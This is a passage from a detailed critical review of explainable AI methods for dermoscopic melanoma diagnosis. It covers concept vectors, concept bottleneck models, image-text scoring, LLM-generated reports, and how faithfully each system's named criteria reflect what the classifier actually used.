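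The results for seborrheic keratosis make that conclusion less secure. Nearly every criterion that raised the melanoma score also raised the seborrheic keratosis score. Lucieri and colleagues point out that network-like structures, dots and blue-grey areas occur in these growths too, which may explain the result. But the same pattern would appear if the vectors mostly pointed away from nevi. The researchers fitted the vectors only on melanomas and nevi, and they describe balancing the image sets by criterion but not by diagnosis. Their findings are therefore consistent with either a network that relies on dermatologists' criteria or vectors that mainly encode the diagnosis.

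### ExAID: a sentence and a map for one lesion

A TCAV score describes a whole class of lesions, but a doctor needs an explanation for a single lesion. In *ExAID*, Lucieri, Bajwa and colleagues (2022) adapted TCAV's concept vectors to explain individual lesions. They trained a new network to separate melanomas from nevi, then fitted a vector for each criterion on Derm7pt and PH2, averaging over 200 runs.

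For a new lesion, ExAID computes a presence score for each criterion and applies two thresholds to grade the evidence as absent, moderate or strong. It then checks whether each criterion counts for or against the predicted diagnosis. Fixed rules turn the results into a sentence that lists any contrary criteria after the word "despite". For example, a lesion might be diagnosed as a nevus because of a typical network, despite moderate evidence of streaks.

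ExAID makes the map by blurring one patch of the image at a time and recording how the criterion's presence score changes. The map highlights the patches that change the score most when blurred. Each criterion gets its own map, so the reader can see where the system found streaks and where it found a veil. An ordinary Grad-CAM explanation has only one heatmap for the whole diagnosis.

The table shows how well ExAID detected the criteria. The figures are macro-averaged F1 scores, which combine missed criteria and false alarms into one number. A score of 100 is perfect, and guessing gives roughly 50 or less.

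| Test images | Streaks | Pigment network | Dots and globules | Regression | Blue-whitish veil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Derm7pt and PH2 | 70.9 | 78.7 | 63.1 | 59.4 | 71.7 |
| ISIC 2016 | 56.5 | no labels | 53.0 | no labels | no labels |
| ISIC 2017 | 51.8 | 50.4 | no labels | no labels | no labels |

ExAID performed moderately well on images from the collections that supplied the labels, but close to chance on other images. Lucieri and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to different annotation standards, and say artefacts in the ISIC images made it worse. Both causes are likely, but a clinic's own images would also differ from the training collections.

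The maps are harder to judge because the researchers compared them with experts' outlines only by eye. Most maps highlighted slightly different regions from the outlines, and some had stray spots outside the lesion. The researchers also set each map's cut-off by hand, according to the size of the structure in that image, which a doctor examining a new lesion could not do.

The best example of ExAID's value is a lesion that the network misclassified as a nevus. ExAID's explanation listed streaks, irregular dots and globules, and a blue-whitish veil as evidence against that diagnosis, which would give a doctor good reason to look again. The network still output "nevus" despite these three signs of melanoma because it doesn't use the criteria scores to make its diagnosis. ExAID reports only whether a criterion counts for or against the diagnosis, not how much, so a criterion that barely affects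 the diagnosis gets the same wording as a decisive one.

A network trained only on diagnoses may also represent the criteria poorly. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) compared linear classifiers fitted to such networks with models trained on the concepts from the start. In one test, the average correlation between predicted and true concept values was 0.72 for the linear classifiers and 0.84 for the models trained on the concepts. The paper adds that even a good linear match gives no clear way to change the network's representation of one concept alone. A doctor who disagrees with ExAID about the streaks therefore can't correct that finding and get a revised diagnosis.

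### Rebuilding the network's last step

A post-hoc concept bottleneck uses the same kind of vectors to compute the diagnosis. In the method of *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), the researcher freezes the trained network and removes its final diagnostic step. She fits one vector per criterion, for which the paper used 50 pairs of images each. Projecting a lesion's activations onto the vectors reduces them to a short list of criteria scores. Finally, she trains a simple classifier on those scores, using images that need only diagnosis labels:

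melanoma score = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ + constant

Here c₁ to cₙ are the criteria scores, and w₁ to wₙ are the weights the classifier learns. Suppose a lesion scores 0.6 for streaks and 1.5 for an atypical network, the weights are 1.0 and 0.8, and the constant is −1.2. The melanoma score is 0.6 + 1.2 − 1.2, or 0.6. Without the streaks it would be zero, the borderline between the two diagnoses. A doctor can follow this arithmetic and see how much each criterion contributed.

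The paper took its skin criteria from Derm7pt and tested the rebuilt models on HAM10000 and ISIC images. The rebuilt models performed as well as the original networks with only eight concepts. An ordinary concept bottleneck model could not have used those collections because their training images had no criteria labels at the time.

*SkinCon* (2023) repeated the approach with 22 general skin concepts and matched or exceeded the original model's performance. Ulcers, telangiectasia (small visible blood vessels) and the colour black pushed the prediction towards malignancy, as a dermatologist would expect, but some other concepts had unexpected effects. Readable weights make these effects easy to find but don't reveal their cause. The model may rely on a misleading pattern, or a concept score may measure something other than the concept it is named after.

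Only the rebuilt model is designed to base its diagnosis on the criteria scores. The original network works as before, and the two models can disagree about a lesion even if they are equally accurate overall. If a hospital displayed the original network's diagnosis beside the rebuilt model's criteria, it would be explaining one classifier with another, which Rudin objects to.

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes a popular variant in which the final classifier receives the raw activations alongside the criteria scores. This helps preserve the original performance but further weakens the link between the criteria and the diagnosis. In the extreme case, the classifier could give every criterion a weight near zero and diagnose from the raw activations, while the screen still listed streaks and pigment network.

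Even without that bypass, the scores may not measure the concepts they are named after. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy can't show whether the scores do, since even random concepts can predict well. They also identify two ways the vectors go wrong.

One problem occurs when the images used to fit the vectors look different from those the model will diagnose. Streaks photographed with one dermatoscope may produce different activations from streaks photographed with another, which would put the boundary in the wrong place. Schmalwasser and colleagues suggest training a simple classifier to tell the two image collections apart, and trusting the criteria scores less if it does so easily. They tested the idea on birds, everyday objects and synthetic shapes, but not on skin. ExAID's near-chance detection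 on ISIC 2017 suggests that the problem also occurs in dermoscopy, although different labelling habits probably contributed.

The other problem arises when a model trained on images and text supplies the concept labels. Consistent labelling mistakes don't cancel out during training the way random ones tend to. If the model labelled every lesion with a ragged border as having irregular streaks, the bottleneck would learn a score for ragged borders and display it as "irregular streaks".

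### Scoring phrases against an image

Image-text models are appealing because they don't need a dermatologist to label the criteria. Kim, Gadgil and colleagues (2024) introduced MONET, the model behind the MILK10k concept labels, in *Transparent medical image AI via an image–text foundation model grounded in medical literature*. MONET was trained on 105,550 image-text pairs from medical papers and textbooks, according to *Synthesized clinical notes enable training robust multimodal AI models*. It can score an image against any phrase a user types, such as "blue-whitish veil", and not only the concepts in the MILK10k labels.

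MONET is designed to describe images, not diagnose them. *Toward trustworthy medical AI via leveraging foundation models*, an account by its developers, lists three uses for the descriptions: checking datasets, checking other models, and building interpretable ones. A MONET score placed beside another classifier's diagnosis has no connection to it. The two become connected only if someone builds a bottleneck from MONET's scores, and then any consistent errors in the scores carry over into the diagnosis.

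*BiomedXPro* (Silva, Eashwara and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses lesions using pairs of opposing descriptions, one of melanoma and one of a benign lesion. An image-text model determines which description in each pair is closer to the image, and that description's diagnosis gets the pair's vote. Pairs that did better on the training images have more weight, and the lesion is classified as melanoma if the pairs voting for melanoma hold more than half the total weight. With three pairs weighted 0.65, 0.60 and 0.55, half the total is 0.90, so any two can outvote the third.

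Google's language model Gemma 3 writes the phrases, starting with 50 pairs. The system scores each pair on labelled images, then gives Gemma a selection of the successful pairs with their scores, and Gemma proposes new ones. After 500 rounds, Gemma groups pairs that mean the same thing, and the system keeps the best from each group.

In BiomedXPro, the votes and their weights fully determine the diagnosis. Its weakness is that it's unclear which visual features the image-text model associates with the phrases. One successful pair for Derm7pt contrasted a "regular, linear arrangement" with a "chaotic, branching pattern". Silva and colleagues match this pair to irregular linear blood vessels, a strong sign of melanoma in that dataset, but neither phrase mentions vessels, and both would describe a pigment network just as well. The researchers leave heatmaps and expert review of the phrases to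 future work.

The system is also not very accurate on melanoma. Its F1 score on Derm7pt was 64.5 with one labelled example per diagnosis and 64.2 with sixteen. That was better than the other prompting methods in the same test, but ExAID's conventionally trained network reached about 80 on its own sample of Derm7pt.

In *MedGrad E-CLIP*, Kamal and Oates (2025) trained an image-text model on PH2 and Derm7pt and drew a separate heatmap for each descriptive phrase, such as "light brown" or "symmetry in 1 axis", to show which regions of the image match it. The heatmaps don't show whether the phrase affected the diagnosis. Kamal and Oates assessed them only by eye, and report that some spread well beyond the intended region. Their 80% test accuracy may also be too high. They describe making flipped and rotated copies of the images before dividing them into training and test sets, so versions of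 the same lesion could have been in both.

### A report from measurements and a language model

*Explainable Melanoma Diagnosis with Contrastive Learning and LLM-based Report Generation* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the ABCD rule, another scoring method, which covers asymmetry, border, colour and differential structures. The software outlines the lesion and measures the first three properties directly. For asymmetry, it compares the lesion with its mirror image. For the border, it averages the curvature of the outline, and for colour, it calculates how much hue, saturation and brightness vary.

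The printed formula for the border measure averages the curvature with its sign. Around any closed outline, inward bends cancel the extra outward bends, so with evenly spaced points the average depends only on the outline's length, not on how jagged it is. The software may use absolute values, which would solve the problem.

Zheng and colleagues left out the fourth property, differential structures such as the pigment network and streaks, because they lacked detailed expert annotations. The report can therefore show a dermatologist that a lesion is lopsided and unevenly coloured, but it can't include most of the criteria on the seven-point checklist.

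The researchers train a layer that places each image close to its own measurements in a shared space, then train the diagnostic step on the image's position there, so the classifier doesn't receive the measurements as inputs. It was 92.8% accurate, compared with 94.3% for the best network without this step. CLIP, a general image-text model, picks matching phrases from a prepared list that includes "blue-gray areas", "ulceration" and "satellite lesions". The language model DeepSeek then writes the report from these phrases and the measurements, which are graded into five levels of severity.

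The measurements are thus indirectly tied to the diagnosis, through the training of the shared space. CLIP's phrases have no such tie, although they can be the most alarming part of the report. One sample report lists satellite lesions as a sign of possible metastasis, but the paper does not test how often such phrases are correct. The same report lists minimal variation in hue, with the comment that this "does not exclude malignancy". The comment is true, but it shows how easily a language model can reconcile a diagnosis with a measurement that doesn't support it.

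Three board-certified dermatologists each read one report on the system as a whole and five on individual lesions, and rated them from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.60 for interpretability, 4.50 for clarity, 4.40 for the usefulness of the measurements, 4.18 for consistency with clinical judgement and 4.00 for clinical applicability. One dermatologist gave 3.5 for applicability and another gave 4.5.

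These scores show that three dermatologists liked the reports, which is weak evidence about dermatologists in general. If only 40% of dermatologists would approve of such a system, a random group of three would still approve unanimously about 6% of the time. More readers would not have fixed the design, because the study didn't compare the reports with a plain diagnosis or a heatmap, or measure whether the reports changed anyone's decisions. The dermatologists also could not have known whether a report described what the classifier had used, so a high score for "interpretability" here measures how plausible the reports seemed.

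### DermoGPT and general models

DermoGPT, by Ru and colleagues, uses a single model for both the criteria and the diagnosis. They started from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that handles images and text, and trained it on the descriptions that Gemini 2.5 Flash had written. The model learned to list the lesion's features first, then reason from them, then give a diagnosis. A second stage of training rewarded its answers according to this sum:

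reward = correct answer + closeness of diagnosis + gate × match of features + correct format

"Closeness" gives partial credit for a related disease. The gate is a number between 0 and 1 that rises with closeness, so the model gets little credit for good features when its diagnosis is bad.

Each term in this reward compares part of the answer with a reference, and none checks whether the diagnosis followed from the features, although Ru and colleagues present the reward as a way to enforce consistency between the two. The features and diagnosis are still somewhat connected, because the model lists the features first and can draw on them when it produces the diagnosis. But it can also draw on the whole image, so the features are not a strict bottleneck.

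One of their experiments suggests that the connection is weak. Without the reward for matching features, the model's score for structured descriptions fell from 59.3 to 48.1, while its score for reasoning based on those features barely changed, from 65.5 to 65.3. If the reasoning depended heavily on the listed features, its score should have fallen more when the features got worse. The evidence is indirect, because another language model graded both tasks by comparing the answers with reference texts.

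The project's benchmark also tests how well general models recognise dermoscopic criteria. It has 5,530 multiple-choice questions based on Derm7pt's labels, and a separate set in which the model chooses the diagnosis of a Derm7pt lesion from four options. Board-certified dermatologists answered the questions too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Reader | Dermoscopic criteria | Diagnosis |
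|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists | 83.0 | 89.0 |
| DermoGPT, final version | 56.9 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 52.9 | 58.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.3 | 54.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 29.7 | 50.4 |

The figures show that a model can write fluently about dermoscopy while often misreading the image. All the models in the table also did better on diagnosis than on criteria. The two sets of questions may differ in difficulty, but a correct diagnosis from one of these models did not guarantee that it had identified the criteria correctly. The general models date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have since replaced them, so the figures don't show what a current model can do.

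Gemini wrote the descriptions that DermoGPT was trained on, so Gemini's result also matters for DermoGPT. DermoGPT still scored 18 points higher than Gemini on the criteria, so it evidently learned more from its training than Gemini's answers on this test would suggest. It scored 26 points lower than the dermatologists.

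## Classifiers trained to recognise the criteria

Researchers with enough annotated images can train a network to recognise the criteria from the start, instead of searching for them in a network trained only on diagnoses. They then have to decide how the diagnosis should follow from the criteria. That choice affects which images they can use for training and whether a doctor can correct the result.

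### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues trained classifiers in which one part predicts concepts from an image and a second part predicts the answer from those predictions alone. Researchers can build such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and training each unit to match its concept. Training requires concept labels, but the finished model needs only an image.

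The researchers compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, the answer part learns from the experts' concept labels, although in use it will receive predicted concepts. In sequential training, the concept part learns first, and the answer part then learns from its predictions, mistakes included. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising a single sum:

total loss = error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts

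A larger λ gives the concepts more weight. When λ is zero, the units are not trained to match their concepts, and the model is an ordinary network.

Koh and colleagues tested the models on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The other was to identify which of 200 species a bird belonged to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The table gives the typical error in the arthritis grade (the root mean square error) and the share of birds misidentified.

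| Model | Error in arthritis grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Network that predicts concepts alongside the answer | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck did not worsen results on X-rays, but it made bird identification somewhat worse. The model in the last row has no bottleneck, because its answer doesn't pass through the concepts.

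A bottleneck lets the user correct a concept and see how the answer changes. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can set that concept to "absent" and the model recalculates the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with radiologists' readings. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But when they trained a joint model with a λ of only 0.01, replacing its concepts with the correct values made the grades slightly less accurate, because its concept scores didn't match the real concepts well.

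Corrections would probably help less in dermoscopy, where experts often disagree about whether a criterion is present. Choosing which concept to correct is also an open problem. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes later designs that connect concepts to the answer through soft rules or decision trees, but notes that the field has no principled way to make corrections.

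### DermX and training a network where to look

A bottleneck constrains what a network predicts but not which parts of the image it uses. The network could learn to predict streaks whenever a ruler is present, if the two occurred together often enough in the training images. Jalaboi, Faye and colleagues (2022) tried to prevent this kind of shortcut in *DermX* by also training a network on regions that dermatologists had outlined.

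The DermX study used 554 ordinary photographs of six conditions, including acne, psoriasis and vitiligo. Eight dermatologists diagnosed each photograph without seeing the reference diagnosis, chose the characteristics that supported their diagnosis, and outlined them. The basic version, DermX, predicts ten characteristics and then combines them with other features of the image to reach a diagnosis. The researchers included these features to preserve information such as the patient's age or skin tone, so DermX is not a strict bottleneck. A second version, DermX+, adds a penalty when the Grad-CAM map for a characteristic does not match the dermatologists' outlines.

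Both versions had an average F1 score of 0.79 for diagnosis, the same as a network trained on diagnoses alone. The dermatologists scored 0.87. The effect of the added penalty on the maps depended on the size of the characteristic. For plaques, which are broad raised patches, the Dice overlap with the outlines rose from 0.43 to 0.61. For pustules it fell from 0.24 to 0.03, and for blackheads from 0.36 to 0.06.

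Jalaboi and colleagues suggest that shrinking the outlines was part of the cause. The network's final grid was nine cells by nine, and a small pustule may almost vanish from the target at that size. DermX+ would then learn to produce a nearly blank map for pustules. Melanoma criteria also include small structures, such as black dots near the edge of a lesion.

### What the 2024 system learns

Chanda and colleagues took the penalty from DermX+ and applied it to melanoma. Their network is a ResNet50 that had already learned to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large public image collection. They trained it further to predict the criteria on their list. Unlike DermX, it has no separate route from the image to the diagnosis. During training it minimises the following sum:

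total loss = 1 × criterion loss + 10 × region loss

The criterion loss is the cross-entropy between the predicted criteria and the dermatologists' labels. It is low when the network gives a high probability to a criterion that the dermatologists recorded, or a low probability to one that they didn't. If they recorded streaks and the network gives streaks a probability of 0.9, the loss for that criterion is −ln(0.9), or about 0.11. If the network is confidently wrong and gives streaks a probability of 0.1, the loss rises to about 2.30.

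The region loss rewards looking in the right place. For each criterion, the training program computes a Grad-CAM map and compares it with the region that the dermatologists outlined:

region loss = 1 − average of [2 × overlap / (size of map + size of outlined region)]

The part in square brackets is the Dice coefficient, calculated on a map whose values vary in strength. Each map's contribution to the average ranges from zero, when it lies entirely outside the outline, to one, when it matches perfectly. Since the region loss has a weight of ten, raising the average overlap by 0.1 reduces the total loss as much as lowering the criterion loss by 1.0. DermX+ used the same weights for these two terms, but it also included a diagnosis loss, which the 2024 system leaves out.

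Without the criterion loss, the network could highlight the right places without learning when a criterion is present. The region loss is needed because the network could otherwise name the right criteria based on the wrong parts of the image. It also trains the network to produce maps that resemble dermatologists' outlines, so a later match between the two is less surprising.

When a criterion is absent, the outlined region is empty, so the printed formula gives an overlap of zero for any map, and making the map fainter does not improve the score. Adding a small constant to the top and bottom of the fraction would fix this, because an empty map would then count as a perfect match. Chanda and colleagues include such a constant when they measure overlap in their results, and may also have used one in training.

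The small structures that DermX+ handled badly could also be a problem here, because ResNet50's final grid is even coarser.

### From criteria to a diagnosis

The system diagnoses melanoma if it detects at least two melanoma criteria, and otherwise it diagnoses a nevus. Chanda and colleagues report that this rule gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. They also compare the rule to the seven-point checklist, which needs at least two criteria to reach the usual threshold of three points.

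The two rules differ more than this comparison suggests. A lesion with only irregular streaks and irregular dots would score two points on the checklist, one for each minor criterion. That is too few to make it suspicious, but the 2024 system would classify it as melanoma. The 2024 system would also classify a lesion with only grey patterns and white areas as melanoma, while the checklist would give it one point, for regression.

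The system diagnoses a lesion as benign when it finds fewer than two melanoma criteria. It does not count nevus criteria, so when it explains a benign diagnosis by "only one pattern and only one colour", the diagnosis would have been the same without the pattern.

### One lesion from score to screen

The network's raw output for each criterion is a number that can be positive or negative. Software converts it to a probability, but neural networks tend to be overconfident, so Chanda and colleagues first apply temperature scaling. This divides the raw score z by a number T, the temperature:

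probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

Developers normally choose the temperature, T, using images that the network hasn't trained on, so that criteria given a probability of 0.8 are present about 80% of the time. A temperature above one moves every probability towards 0.5.

In an invented example, a woman has a dark mole on her calf. The table shows three melanoma criteria, each with a temperature of 1.5. The system is assumed to detect a criterion when its probability is above 0.5.

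| Criterion | Raw score | Probability without scaling | Probability with scaling | Result on screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thick reticular or branched lines | 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.83 | "Strong evidence", with outline |
| Black dots or globules near the edge | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.65 | "Some evidence", no outline |
| Grey patterns | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0.27 | Not shown |

The system has detected two melanoma criteria, so it diagnoses melanoma. Its explanation uses a second threshold, describing detected criteria with a scaled probability above 0.7 as "strong evidence" and the others as "some evidence". The woman's dermatologist would read that the lesion is a melanoma, with strong evidence of thick lines and some evidence of black dots. The image would show an outline around the lines only, because the system outlines criteria above 0.7. If none passes that threshold, it outlines the highest-scoring criterion.

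Temperature scaling did not affect the diagnosis in this example, because dividing the logit by T never moves a probability across 0.5. It did change the wording for the dots, whose unscaled score of 0.71 would have counted as strong evidence. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they took the 0.7 threshold from earlier research on unscaled scores, so it may be stricter in their system than it was there.

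The diagnosis also depended on the dots. If the dermatologist decides that they are tiny air bubbles under the dermatoscope, she can discount them, which leaves one melanoma criterion, and the system's rule then classifies the lesion as a nevus. Koh and colleagues had this kind of correction in mind, and the 2024 rule is simple enough to apply without a computer. But the display made the correction harder because it did not show her where the system had found the dots.

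Descriptions of what the clinicians in the reader study saw are inconsistent. According to one passage in the 2024 paper, the text included both levels of evidence, as in the example. According to another, there was an explanation for each criterion above 0.7, or for the top one if none qualified. The research group later wrote that the clinicians had seen all the predicted criteria, including those with low confidence.

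### Why the system draws outlines

Chanda and colleagues designed the display with two dermatologists, who disliked the usual rainbow-coloured heatmap. It covered the lesion, so they had to switch between the heatmap and the original image to check whether a feature was there, which they found tedious and unsuitable for making a diagnosis. The researchers therefore replaced the colours with a polygon around the most influential area for each criterion, leaving the skin inside visible. They also tried darkening the image slightly outside the polygon, but the dermatologists objected that this made the rest of the lesion harder to assess.

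The reasons are practical and convincing, but they come from only two people, both co-authors of the study, one of whom had annotated every image in the collection. Other dermatologists might prefer a heatmap they could turn on and off, and Chanda and colleagues suggest that a real medical device should offer both heatmaps and polygons. They consider their polygons unsuitable for clinical use in their present form.

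A polygon also loses information, because it marks everything inside the line the same way, while a heatmap shows where influence peaks and how it fades around that spot. The polygon's size depends on the cut-off, which the paper describes both as the top 20% of the map's values and as values of 0.7 or higher. If the first description means a fifth of the image's pixels, the polygon would be about as large for a few dots as for a network that covers the whole lesion.

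### Do the criteria cost accuracy?

On 200 test lesions, the 2024 system had a balanced accuracy of 81% (95% confidence interval 75.6% to 86.3%). A ResNet50 trained without the annotations reached 80% (74.4% to 85.4%). Chanda and colleagues also tested two more elaborate classifiers that don't use criteria. One, which relies on an attention mechanism, reached 79%. The other, which combines 18 networks and is based on the winning entry in a 2020 skin cancer competition, reached 81.5%.

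Chanda and colleagues concluded that they "refute the widely accepted notion" of a trade-off between performance and interpretability, based on these results and on heatmaps that focused more on the lesion than the plain network's did. They had already made this claim in their March 2023 preprint, which compared their classifier with only one baseline. The published paper added the two elaborate classifiers and repeated the main comparison with eight different networks. The version with criteria did better in six.

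The added tests help, but the claim is still too strong. Half of the test lesions were melanomas, so balanced accuracy is the share of lesions diagnosed correctly, and the one-point lead over the plain ResNet50 is about two lesions. If exactly one model was right on 30 of the 200 lesions, with the criteria model ahead by 16 to 14, the 95% interval for the difference would run from roughly four points worse to six points better, and a four-point loss would matter in a clinic. Doing better in six of eight networks is also fairly weak evidence. If each comparison were a coin toss, a given side would win at least six about 14% of the time, and these comparisons were not independent, because they used the same lesions.

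A single interpretable model that matches the accuracy of a plain one disproves the idea that interpretability always reduces accuracy. Jalaboi and colleagues concluded much the same from DermX, writing that explainability does not "necessarily" reduce predictive power. Whether it reduces accuracy in a particular task probably depends on how much of the information needed for the answer is in the concepts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis by looking for bone spurs and narrowed joints, so a model restricted to those concepts loses little accuracy. Melanoma is different because pathologists diagnose it from tissue under a microscope, and dermoscopic criteria are imperfect clues to that diagnosis.

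Chanda and colleagues seem to accept this elsewhere in the same paper, where they write that guiding the system towards human-like explanations sacrifices its potential to recognise patterns that people don't notice. They think this trade-off is worthwhile because doctors can check familiar criteria, which is a reasonable position.

The larger drawback may be that the 2024 system could learn only from images in which dermatologists had marked the criteria, while a plain classifier could learn from any image with a confirmed diagnosis. The comparison with the plain ResNet50 did not test this, because both models were trained on the same 1,460 annotated lesions. Concept labels can partly make up for having fewer images. In the X-ray test by Koh and colleagues, a sequential bottleneck trained on a quarter of the images performed about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. The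 bottleneck had no such advantage on birds, and it is unknown whether melanoma criteria are as informative as the X-ray concepts.

The 2024 results support only the conclusion that, with the same modest set of images, a ResNet50 that diagnosed through criteria did about as well as one that didn't.

### The 2025 redesign

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025) write that their earlier classifier did not generalise well enough because it had learned only from annotated images, which limited its training data. They gave the new version two outputs, one for the diagnosis and one for the criteria, so that it could also learn from images without annotations. These train only the diagnosis output. Annotated images train both outputs, and the region loss still applies to them.

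This let them add 1,654 lesions from a collection gathered at several clinics to the 1,981 from HAM10000. Biopsies had confirmed all the diagnoses. They kept one image per lesion and used 80% of the lesions for training, 10% for validation and 10% for an internal test. They also held back the images from one clinic as an external test.

The number of training images barely rose, from 2,646 for the 2024 system to at most about 2,900 if all 3,635 lesions were available for the split. Many of the earlier images were repeat photographs of the same lesions. The new set covered up to twice as many lesions, from more clinics, which probably helps more than extra photographs of the same ones.

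The table gives balanced accuracy, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Classifier | Internal test | External test |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 system | 86.5% (83.2% to 90.0%) | 76.9% (71.6% to 82.1%) |
| Plain ResNet50 | 83.6% (79.3% to 87.7%) | 77.1% (71.8% to 82.3%) |

The 2025 system was 2.9 points more accurate than the plain network on the internal test, but it lost this lead at the external clinic, where its accuracy fell by 9.6 points and the plain network's by 6.5. The intervals are wide enough that chance could explain both the internal lead and the steeper fall. The redesign was meant to improve generalisation, but the external test provides no evidence that the system generalises better than an ordinary classifier. It may generalise better than the 2024 system, which the researchers did not test on that clinic's images.

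Comparing the 86.5% with the 81% from 2024 is also risky because the test lesions were different. The plain ResNet50 scored 3.6 points higher in the 2025 test than its counterpart did in 2024, so most of the apparent 5.5-point improvement may have come from easier lesions or better training data.

The results are weaker evidence about the trade-off than they seem, because the 2025 system is no longer a bottleneck. It resembles the network in the last row of Koh and colleagues' table, which predicts concepts alongside the answer. That design had the lowest error on birds and beat the ordinary network on X-rays, so learning the criteria can apparently help a network even when its diagnosis doesn't have to be computed from them. But editing a concept in such a network doesn't change the answer, and the diagnosis no longer has to follow from the criteria on the screen. A dermatologist who rejects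 the black dots can't recount and get a different diagnosis, as she could with the 2024 system.

The new display still combines text with a polygon, but it shows only the explanation in which the system has the most confidence. Chanda and colleagues argue that the longer list in the 2024 study may have confused clinicians, and that the most confident explanation is more likely to be correct. Both points are plausible. For the woman with the mole on her calf, the new display would show the thick lines but not the dots.

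## Whether the named criteria match what the classifier used in the image

The 2024 system might report thick lines in the mole on a woman's calf because the network detected them. But the score could also come from something that often appears with thick lines in the training images, such as a ruler placed beside suspicious moles. Or the network may have recognised a likely melanoma from the lesion's overall appearance and raised the scores of all the criteria melanomas tend to have. Training on these labels partly encourages this last shortcut, because the annotators knew each diagnosis when they chose the criteria. The dermatologist would read the same explanation in all three cases, and it might be correct even if the network did not detect thick lines.

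Chanda and colleagues tested their system in four ways. Three of the tests depend on Grad-CAM maps, so they are only as reliable as Grad-CAM. The remaining test compares the system's criteria with those that clinicians chose.

### Four checks on the 2024 system

To see whether the network relied on the lesion or on the skin around it, the researchers divided the average heatmap value inside the lesion by the average outside. Over 196 images, the ratio was 35.9 (95% confidence interval 30.7 to 42), compared with 4.1 (3.4 to 4.7) for the plain ResNet50. The gap is large, although the 4.1 is presumably a median or an average without the extreme values, because four of the plain network's ratios were above 300, and those alone would bring a simple mean above 6.

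This is good evidence that the system's heatmaps stay on the lesion, and it makes it less likely that a ruler at the edge of the picture influenced the system. Some of the improvement came directly from training, because the region loss rewarded maps that matched the dermatologists' outlines. The ratio can't support Chanda and colleagues' stronger conclusion that the plain network "learned false associations significantly more often". Grad-CAM maps are coarse, so some of the heatmap will spill over the lesion's edge even if the network used only the lesion. The ratio would also miss misleading cues that lie on the lesion, such as hairs, or that affect the whole image, such as a pink tint.

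The second check replaced the pixels that the heatmap marked as important with random values and measured how much the network's output score changed. The researchers did this for 200 images, with cut-offs for importance from 5 to 95, and concluded that the system's explanations remained faithful. Of the four checks, only this one can show that the marked region affects the output. However, a mole with a patch of random pixels looks unlike anything in the training set, so the score may change because of the noise rather than the loss of a criterion. Randomising an unmarked patch of the same size would show how much the noise contributes. Even then, the result would apply only to the region as a whole. If the region contains both thick lines and grey patterns, randomising it destroys both, so the check can't show which of them had raised the score for thick lines.

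For the third check, the researchers compared the heatmaps with the regions that clinicians had outlined to explain their own diagnoses. The mean Dice coefficient was 0.48 for the 2024 system and 0.39 for the plain network. The 2024 system's training rewarded overlap with dermatologists' outlines, so its higher score mainly shows that the training worked, including on new lesions.

The network could also reach a coefficient of 0.48 without finding any criterion. A heatmap that covered the whole lesion would score 0.5 if the clinician had outlined a third of it. The comparison seems to have pooled all the regions in an image, as it had to for the plain network, which has no criteria. It therefore doesn't show that the system marked "thick lines" where the clinicians saw them.

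The last check measured how much the system's criteria overlapped with a clinician's. The mean overlap was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two clinicians. When the system and the clinician both diagnosed melanoma, the overlap was 0.46, and when both diagnosed a nevus, it was 0.23. Judging from these averages, the overlap was close to zero when they disagreed about the diagnosis. The median overlap was also near zero, so the two lists of criteria had nothing in common in about half of the comparisons.

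Chanda and colleagues describe the results of the last two checks as "strong alignment". For the criteria, it is more accurate to say that the system disagreed with clinicians about as much as they disagreed with one another. That may be the best that anyone can expect when experts dispute the criteria, but it is a low standard. This level of agreement also doesn't rule out the possibility that the system chose criteria to fit its diagnosis. A network that recognised melanomas by their overall appearance and then listed the usual criteria would also agree with clinicians best when both diagnosed melanoma.

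A better test would use lesions in which the criterion does not match the diagnosis, such as nevi with thick, uneven pigment networks. If the score for thick lines stayed high in those nevi, the classifier would probably be responding to the lines. The test would need labels from dermatologists who, unlike the 2024 annotators, did not know the diagnosis.

### Ink, covered lesions and heatmaps of untrained networks

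Classifiers have relied on irrelevant cues before. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) recounts in its introduction an experiment with surgical skin markings, the ink lines that doctors draw around a lesion. The markings raised the melanoma scores of a certified network and reduced its specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%, which means about 38 more false alarms for every 100 nevi.

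*Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) cites a network that reached an AUC of 73% on images in which the lesion was completely covered. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign lesion. Guessing would give 50%, so the network must have used differences in the rest of the picture.

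Heatmaps should expose such cues, but some are not sensitive to what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers. This erases what the network learned, so its heatmaps should change greatly. Rahman and colleagues note that some kinds of heatmap did not change.

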